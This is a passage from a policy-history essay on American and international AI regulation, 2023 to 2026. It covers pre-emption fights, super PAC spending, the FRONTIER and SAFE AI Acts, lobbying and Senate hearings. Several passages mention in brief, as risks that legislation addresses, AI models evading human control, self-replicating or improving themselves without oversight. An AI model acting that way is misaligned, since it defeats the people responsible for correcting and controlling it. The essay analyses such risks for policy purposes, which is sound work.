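Republican leaders were seeking support for another version by November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to put it in the annual defence act, which the hawks had used successfully, but Congress left it out. In December, Trump signed an order that created a team in the Justice Department to sue states and told the Commerce Department to identify objectionable laws. In a letter published by the Office of Representative Gabe Evans, lawmakers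 asked the Commerce Department to consider Colorado's act. The order gave opponents of state laws a way to threaten states, but a president cannot repeal a state's statute.

In June 2026 supporters of pre-emption offered federal safety rules in return for a three-year override of state laws on model development. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the proposal as the Great American AI Act (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would also have written CAISI into statute and could have displaced all three state laws on frontier developers.

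The trade divided people who wanted federal rules. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but that its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to ArcaMax. NetChoice, an industry group, also objected, telling the Washington Examiner that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" might expose trade secrets.

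Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft and reissued its main provisions in July as the FRONTIER Act. They narrowed the pre-emption, and the consumer group Public Knowledge supported the new version, according to a release on Capitol Releases. It preserved state laws on children, the use of AI and matters such as consumer protection. But the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, RAISE and the Illinois law as examples of the statutes the pre-emption clause was meant to displace. By December a further revision had removed the threat to stronger state laws, and neither of the other major bills contained one. Hashim and colleagues called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

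### How the coalitions regrouped

In 2023 most of the contest took place in offices and hearing rooms. By 2026 it had extended to elections, with the frontier developers on opposite sides. Much of the campaign money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, the best-funded super PAC opposed to state regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing. Its donors included the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave another $25 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, whose network supported candidates from both parties who wanted binding rules for frontier developers. These figures come from *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026).

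One of those groups had no real equivalent in 2023. Gage calls its members AI populists and says they think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. Two committees represented them: Guardrails Alliance, which raised money from AI workers, a teachers' union and a professors' association, and Tomorrow Together, which was run by Democratic campaign staff. Both committees campaigned on jobs, data centres and the political power of AI companies. The AI Now Institute had made a similar argument in 2023 but had no election money. Gage found that AI ethics groups still had influence in 2026 but did no political spending.

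By 6 November 2026, three days after the midterm elections, Leading the Future and its allies had spent $27.9 million, and safety and populist committees together had spent $44.4 million. The totals depend on what one counts. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) had already put spending by Leading the Future and its affiliates at $28.4 million in mid-October. It also classed both populist committees as safety groups, so the $44.4 million does not measure the safety advocates' own strength.

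Leading the Future's difficulties began before the vote. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected, and the committee reported no new donations in the third quarter. It had spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener won the House seat Pelosi was leaving, with help from a super PAC that had received money from Public First.

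In November, Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive races it entered. All ten candidates whom the populist committees opposed also lost. But most of those candidates were Republicans, and the Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day. Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave. Public First's results strengthen her warning, since it backed candidates in both parties on the same issue. Of the candidates Gage lists, all four Democrats won, but only one of the five Republicans did. If Public First's spending had been decisive, party should have mattered less. One populist target, Jimmy Gomez of Los Angeles, was a Democrat, so the wave does not explain his defeat, but one race is very little evidence.

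Votes on data centres are better evidence of public opinion because voters were not choosing between candidates or parties. Local voters voted against the industry on 40 of 41 measures across ten states, though they may have cared more about electricity bills, water or noise than about AI itself. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so the poll cannot show how many people voted because of the safety of frontier models.

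### Two federal bills at the end of 2026

The 2026 midterms gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, and AI became an issue in the contest for Senate majority leader. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, to ask for a plan on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted outside evaluation of models and support for open-source innovation, and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI without people in control. Four days later, Van Hollen promised compulsory independent evaluation and liability for developers (Giella, 2026). In 2023, safety advocates had relied on fellows and private briefings to bring such ideas to senators.

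Two of the three main bills before Congress show how those ideas had developed. (Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act, the third, would require licences.) The July text of the FRONTIER Act used three levels of duty:

- Any developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on it and notify the government of critical safety incidents.
- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly audit.
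- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess their safety measures continually.

If such an organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one, renewable only on fresh evidence. The bill defined a catastrophe as a single incident that caused at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident counted, such as a weapons attack or a model evading control, so the definition would not cover biased hiring software, regardless of how many applicants it rejected.

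The verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That test is flexible, but two competent verifiers could easily disagree, and the developer would choose and pay its own verifier. Because of that conflict of interest, the bill would have Congress's auditors report every year on the verifiers' independence. The December version still relied on private verifiers and, as Hashim and colleagues report, set no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who had led the July version with Trahan, had not formally joined the revised one.

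The SAFE AI Act is stricter. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and draft text on 2 December, which Targeted News Service carried. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called the act "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

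| Idea from 2023 | Who had proposed it | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert checks from outside the company | Altman, Alstott | Private verifiers | Government evaluators |
| A public power to stop a dangerous model | Supporters of licensing | Yes | Yes, including before release |
| Incident reports | Blumenthal and Hawley | Yes, in the July text | Yes |
| Liability for harm | The pause letter, Hawley | No new liability in the July text | Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
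| Limits on the pace of development | The pause letter, OpenAI's post on superintelligence | None in the July text | CAISI could limit growth in capabilities or in the resources used |

The last row is the biggest change from the proposals that officials took seriously in 2023. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The pause letter asked for a halt of fixed length, whereas this power would let officials adjust the speed. To use it, they would need a way to measure how fast capabilities were growing, which is a harder version of the testing problem that "Frontier AI Regulation" left unsolved.

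Neither bill can solve the problem of open weights, because an emergency order cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Testing an open model before release therefore matters more than any emergency power.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the secretary's emergency powers would apply almost at once. Its passage is far from certain. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The White House was moving faster without a statute, and its Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

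## Was preparation what decided the outcome?

A coalition can prepare for years and still have no effect on what governments do. In 2023 officials adopted some of the proposals that were ready, such as reports on very large training runs, but not others, such as licences. Open-source advocates won lighter duties for most open models in Europe, although they had written their plan in only about six weeks.

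Four other causes were at work in the same months: money and access to officials, the political mood, institutions that make laws hard to pass, and the rapid pace of the technology's development. Each would leave different evidence.

| Possible cause | Evidence to expect if it decided the outcome |
|---|---|
| Preparation | Governments adopt proposals that were finished before officials asked for them, including details from the earlier drafts |
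| Money and access | The coalitions that spend most and see officials most often get what they want, and get more of it as they spend more |
| Political mood | Policy changes when public opinion or the governing party changes, whoever has a plan ready |
| Institutions | The same proposal succeeds where few people have to agree and fails where many do |
| Pace of the technology | Governments act soon after a new ability appears, and on the dangers that it raises |

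### What the lobbying money bought

At first sight, the lobbying figures support the view that money decided the outcome. Cheng and Tanglis (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, searched five years of federal disclosures for the consumer group Public Citizen. The number of lobbyists working on AI had been fairly steady since 2019, then rose by 120 percent, from 1,552 in 2022 to 3,410 in 2023. Corporations and their trade groups had hired 85 percent of them.

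These totals overstate the pressure on frontier AI policy. Cheng and Tanglis counted every pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so someone who worked for both Apple and Oracle counts twice. The 3,410 pairings involved 2,136 people. Their search terms also included "autonomous" and "facial recognition", which brought in companies interested in self-driving cars. The technology industry accounted for only 20 percent of the lobbyists. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 64 lobbyists, more than Microsoft. Many of these clients probably cared about rules for using AI in banking, insurance or transport and had no view on licences for frontier models.

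Some of the lobbying was also a response to policy. The number of lobbyists who contacted the White House about AI rose from 323 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth. President Biden signed his executive order a month into that quarter, and companies then wanted to influence how agencies carried it out.

The companies at the centre of the licensing debate spent little on lobbying. According to Raw Story, OpenAI reported no federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2023, a period that includes Sam Altman's Senate testimony and the July commitments. Anthropic reported $210,000, partly to seek a bigger budget for NIST. Access did not depend on lobbying budgets for these two companies, whose chief executives could see the president without hiring anyone to arrange it.

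Lawmakers and lobbyists credit industry's campaign for the absence of federal legislation, ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports. Lobbyists have an obvious reason to say so, and events in 2025 suggest that spending does not decide policy by itself. By then one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026). Public Citizen found that 91 of the 100 organisations that hired the most AI lobbyists that year were corporations or corporate trade associations. Yet the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, and California and New York adopted laws that industry groups had opposed. Congress still passed no binding rules for frontier models, so industry's spending may have helped to prevent a law, but it was not enough to get one passed.

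Industry does not seem to dominate through written evidence either. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments that companies, universities, campaigners and others had sent to federal agencies on 40 AI matters. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups did, while universities, governments and civil-society organisations cited more research and law. This does not fit one theory of capture, which holds that companies swamp regulators with technical material. However, the study did not measure what officials did with the comments, and a company that can get a private meeting has less need to write.

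### Who spoke to the Senate

Hearing records show who got to speak to lawmakers. Leach studied about 15 hours of testimony from the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Richard Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then coded their testimony statement by statement, marking passages of up to six lines and writing memos on the understandings of AI that participants shared. She gives representative quotations but does not count how often each idea came up.

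She identifies three shared beliefs: AI will bring tremendous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies are advancing the nation's values as they build it. In her account, industry witnesses introduced these beliefs and senators adopted them, which made strict rules seem futile or unpatriotic.

Her best evidence is that senators dropped the witnesses' caveats. In May 2023 Altman said he hoped AI would one day help cure cancer, but added that existing systems could not. In July Blumenthal listed curing cancer among the technology's "enormously productive uses". He also compared AI to a gold rush and said he did not think a pause would happen. Two witnesses at the July hearing, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the letter asking for a pause.

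Other quotations fit her account less well. Senator Cory Booker said in May that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle, four months before Nvidia's chief scientist used the same image, so Booker cannot have learned it from him. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, at least $14 quadrillion, came from Russell, a university professor who fears losing control of the technology. Blumenthal believed AI was unstoppable, but he and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's two leaders, still proposed licensing that September, in one of the year's strictest plans. They probably would not have done so if industry had shaped the subcommittee's thinking as thoroughly as Leach suggests.

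Leach says the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and puts industry's share at "ten of sixteen". Her appendix lists 21 witnesses, and a recount shows a more mixed group than she describes.

| Witnesses | Number |
|---|---|
| Technology company executives | 8 |
| Researchers whom Leach also assigns to the technology industry | 3 |
| People who had left the technology industry | 2 |
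| Other academics | 4 |
| Media companies and their trade associations | 3 |
| State government | 1 |

Industry's share of the 21 witnesses is 38 percent counting only executives, 52 percent with the three researchers added, and 62 percent with the two former insiders as well. Those two, Helen Toner and William Saunders, had both left OpenAI and testified at a hearing for insiders, so they were hardly speaking for the companies. Only three witnesses worked for frontier developers: Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. None of the 21 represented a union or a civil-rights organisation, which is stronger evidence of unequal access than the number of executives.

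Chuck Schumer's closed AI Insight Forums had a similar reputation. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* reported that 13 of the 22 guests expected at the first one were technology chief executives. Later guest lists were broader. According to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), 44 of the 108 guests at the first six forums came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. *2023’s most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) gives a total of 165 guests over nine forums.

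By then, most senators had stopped coming. More than 65 attended the first forum, where they heard Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Apart from the four hosts, only two senators attended any part of the eighth, on catastrophic risk. Its 17 guests included Bengio, Russell, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a group that warns of extinction), staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, an Andreessen Horowitz partner and the director of the research group Data & Society. Schumer gave each guest 30 seconds to estimate the probability of doom. Russell told Miller that almost all of those who answered zero had a financial interest in AI.

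The ninth forum, on national security, had the least balanced guest list. Most of the guests came from defence contractors, technology companies and security think tanks, while two groups represented civil liberties and one union attended. Eric Schmidt represented the Special Competitive Studies Project, and the Center for a New American Security and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology also sent representatives.

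These guests were not writing a law. Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) had noted beforehand that committee staff would do any substantive work, and Senator Mike Rounds, one of the hosts, handed the subject to the committees after the last session. At the first forum, every guest raised a hand when Schumer asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. In late November he expected legislation within months, but Congress passed no comprehensive AI law. Attendance was therefore a poor guide to results for every group.

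### A favourable mood and a Congress that could not act

The political mood in 2023 favoured action on AI. That autumn, Senator Todd Young, another of the hosts, said he had expected more disagreement about the role of government. Abroad, the G7 group of rich democracies agreed a code of conduct for AI developers that emphasised risks, including models that copy themselves.

Public worry made politicians willing to act, but it did not decide which proposals won. Most Americans in YouGov's April survey supported a pause, yet no government adopted one.

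The mood does help explain what happened afterwards. Lawfare describes the G7 giving more attention to AI's benefits in 2024, alongside the risks. The change in mood also fits President Trump's revocation of Biden's order, but it doesn't explain why the testing institute, the chip controls and many of the safeguards for government AI survived under his administration.

Institutions explain the outcome better than preparation does. Rishi Sunak's summit "beat the odds," according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), and he needed no new law to create a safety institute, whereas an American licensing agency needed an act of Congress.

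Jeff Alstott's six recommendations of September 2023 allow a comparison within one country, because the preparation behind them was much the same. Biden's order included weaker versions of four but left out Alstott's plan for independent assessors, which would have needed a statute. That plan was also the most burdensome of the six, so the need for a statute may not be the only reason it was left out.

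Privacy campaigners also failed to get a law passed, even though they had a finished text and support from both parties. In 2022 a House committee approved a compromise bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, by an overwhelming bipartisan majority. At Schumer's sixth forum in November 2023, the head of the advocacy group Public Knowledge was still hoping that somebody would reintroduce it. The absence of an AI licensing law is therefore weak evidence that its supporters had prepared badly or that its opponents had lobbied well. Tran and colleagues cite research that links this kind of gridlock to presidents' growing use of executive orders and agency rules, the route AI policy took.

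Gridlock does not explain every outcome. The EU's AI Act passed despite resistance from three national governments, and it helped that the bill was already under negotiation when ChatGPT appeared. Gridlock also does not explain why Biden's order included some reporting duties and not others.

### The technology's own pace

ChatGPT explains why 2023 was the year. Before its release, Congress had shown little interest in the subject, however many papers think tanks wrote.

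It explains the content of the rules much less well. A government reacting to the visible problems of early 2023 would have concentrated on chatbots inventing facts, fraud, cheating in schools and the use of copyrighted work. Biden's reporting rule instead covered larger future models and dangers such as evading human control, which no chatbot had done. Nothing in the news that year would have led an official to a threshold of 10²⁶ operations or a test for self-replication. Specialists had to supply both, and their contribution is the clearest evidence that preparation affected policy in 2023.

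In 2026, the Trump administration asked for AI models to be tested before release only after Anthropic had announced Mythos. Both the timing and the concern with cyberattacks fit the idea that technology drives policy, but safety advocates and some developers had already recommended such tests in 2023.

Preparation therefore seems to have been one of several causes, each of which affected a different part of the outcome. New technology and the public mood largely determined when governments acted, institutions determined whether the result was a law, an order or a promise, and prepared proposals supplied much of the detail. Access to officials affected whose proposals they read. A coalition needed all of these at once to win a binding, lasting rule, which is one reason so few did.

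### Four verdicts on who gained and why

Researchers and commentators who have looked at the same events have reached different conclusions, partly because they were explaining different things.

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing in the Policy Process?*, apply John Kingdon's multiple streams framework and conclude that the largest technology companies gained most. They treat ChatGPT as a focusing event that further concentrated power in those companies. They also add a technology stream to Kingdon's three, because a company that controls the technology can influence which problems officials see, which solutions look feasible and which interests politicians hear from. Their sequel, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), describes these companies as active in every stream, at every stage of policymaking and in many policy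 areas at once.

The sequel also accepts that the effects depend on institutional and political constraints. This concession is important because a company can be present in every policy debate and still lose some of them. Google and Microsoft wanted different things in both Washington and Brussels, so they could not both prevail. In their interviews, Wei and colleagues likewise found much concern about industry's influence but little belief that industry had already captured policy.

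In a conference paper, Müller-Perron and a co-author (2025) used the advocacy coalition framework and found a different winner. They divided the groups competing over American AI policy under Biden into "ethical regulationists", who wanted stricter controls, and "innovation regulationists", who wanted as little regulation as possible. After comparing the two sides' beliefs, resources and strategies, they concluded that the second group had steered policy towards limited regulation.

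That matches how little Congress did. But dividing the debate into two sides leaves no obvious place for OpenAI, which was asking for licensing in May 2023, or for national-security hawks, who wanted strict rules on exports and light ones at home. A deadlocked Congress also produces limited regulation without outside pressure. Crediting the anti-regulation side with the outcome therefore requires evidence that a stricter bill would have passed without it.

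Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, was more interested in the losers. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that the window was too small for what safety advocates tried to push through it. He identifies several ways in which their ambition hurt them:

- To justify strict rules on future models, advocates had to paint vivid dangers. Some officials came to see AI-assisted pathogens as more urgent than later evidence supported, and the advocates lost credibility.
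- Rules on future risks impose costs at once, while the benefits come later and nobody notices a disaster that did not happen.
- Alliances with unions and civil-society groups made safety look partisan, and the fights over binding rules brought opponents together in a coalition that would be ready for the next bill.

Leicht thinks advocates should have concentrated on building and protecting the AI safety institutes, which had made fewer enemies and could speak with authority when the risks became concrete. The American institute outlasted the executive order, which supports part of this view. Leicht also expected the opposition to be more effective next time, but that prediction has held up less well. California enacted SB 53, the narrower successor to the vetoed bill, within a year, and by late 2026 Congress was considering stronger measures than anything it had drafted in 2023. In a later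 essay, *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht called the 2023 approach obsolete because the politics had changed.

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations argues in a *Foreign Affairs* essay that governments settled few of AI's problems because they tried to deal with too many at once. Schumer's forums covered topics from songwriters' copyright to doomsday scenarios, and he admitted in December 2023 that legislation might struggle to "tackle every single issue". *The AI Trilemma*, a Spillover podcast episode based partly on the essay, describes how hard it is to stay ahead of China while calming public anxiety about AI.

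The fate of one narrow bill suggests that a shorter agenda would have run into the same obstacles. Amy Klobuchar's proposal to ban deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates had Republican and Democratic sponsors and Microsoft's endorsement, and Schumer made AI in elections one of his highest priorities. Congress still did not pass the bill before the 2024 elections. If breadth was the main obstacle, narrow bills should have done better, though one case cannot refute Mallaby.

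Mallaby's 2026 book ends with another explanation. As RealClearBooks' *The Oppenheimer of AI* (2026) summarises it, competition for supremacy in AI overrode the people and commitments that stood for safety. Both explanations could be correct, but their lessons differ. Advocates can shorten their list of demands, but that would not make OpenAI, Google or China compete less.

### Was it worth trying early?

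Leicht himself gives the best reply to his criticism, which is that if advocates believed 2023 was their only chance, they were not too ambitious and perhaps should have tried harder. A law that passes too late to prevent a catastrophe is worthless, so making an imperfect attempt may be better than waiting for a better time and never making one.

Whether that reply succeeds depends on four probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that an early push wins lasting rules, and *q* the chance that a second window opens in time. Let *a* be the chance of success in that second window after a failed early push, and *b* the chance if advocates had waited. Pushing early is the better choice when

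p + (1 − p) × q × a > q × b.

Suppose the early push has a 10 percent chance of success and makes enemies who reduce the chance of winning later from 50 percent to 30 percent. The left side is then 0.10 + 0.27*q* and the right side is 0.50*q*, so pushing early is better if *q* is below about 43 percent. If the early push doesn't reduce the chance of winning later, so that *a* equals *b*, pushing early is better whatever the value of *q*.

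People who expected AI to escape human control within a few years had reason to think *q* was small. A second window did open in 2026, but that doesn't show their estimate was unreasonable. The events of 2026 are more useful for judging whether early work damaged later efforts. Legislators reused the 10²⁶ threshold, the testing institute and the idea of incident reports, all of which date from 2023. Early work may therefore have helped later efforts as well as harmed them, and Leicht counts mainly the harm.

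The calculation leaves out the possibility that an early law is bad. A threshold can become outdated, and a licensing agency might spend decades protecting the companies it licenses. The case for acting early is therefore good for measures that officials can easily revise, such as reporting duties and testing institutes. It is much weaker for a permanent licensing system, for which robust tests did not yet exist.

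### Why one episode cannot settle the cause

Preparation and the four other possible causes could each be present or absent, which gives 32 possible combinations. The United States in 2023 is one of them. Britain and the EU add two more, but the three cases are not independent, because the same companies lobbied in all three places and the governments watched each other. Biden signed his executive order on AI two days before Britain's Bletchley summit began.

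The effect of preparation is also hard to separate from that of funding, even when a study finds that prepared groups did well. Open Philanthropy's grants paid for research, trained fellows and helped place them in Senate offices, so the same money bought both preparation and access. Success in turn attracts money, because donors and clients prefer organisations that officials already consult.

Overlapping coalitions make it harder still to say who won. Analysts can count RAND's Jason Matheny as a safety advocate or, because he sat on the national-security commission, as a hawk, and that choice determines which coalition they credit with the reporting rule. Analysts also choose how many coalitions to count. Müller-Perron and the co-author used two, while *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) used three, each represented by a single text, from the Machine Intelligence Research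 Institute, Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute respectively. That division suits the paper's purpose of comparing visions of the future, but it leaves out the hawks and the companies that build frontier models.

When a government does what a group wanted, that alone does not show that the group influenced the decision. Tran and colleagues repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning against inferring capture from such a match, and the same caution applies to claims of benign influence. Dated drafts, officials' emails and records of who suggested which clause would be far better evidence. For Biden's order, they could show where the 10²⁶ threshold came from.
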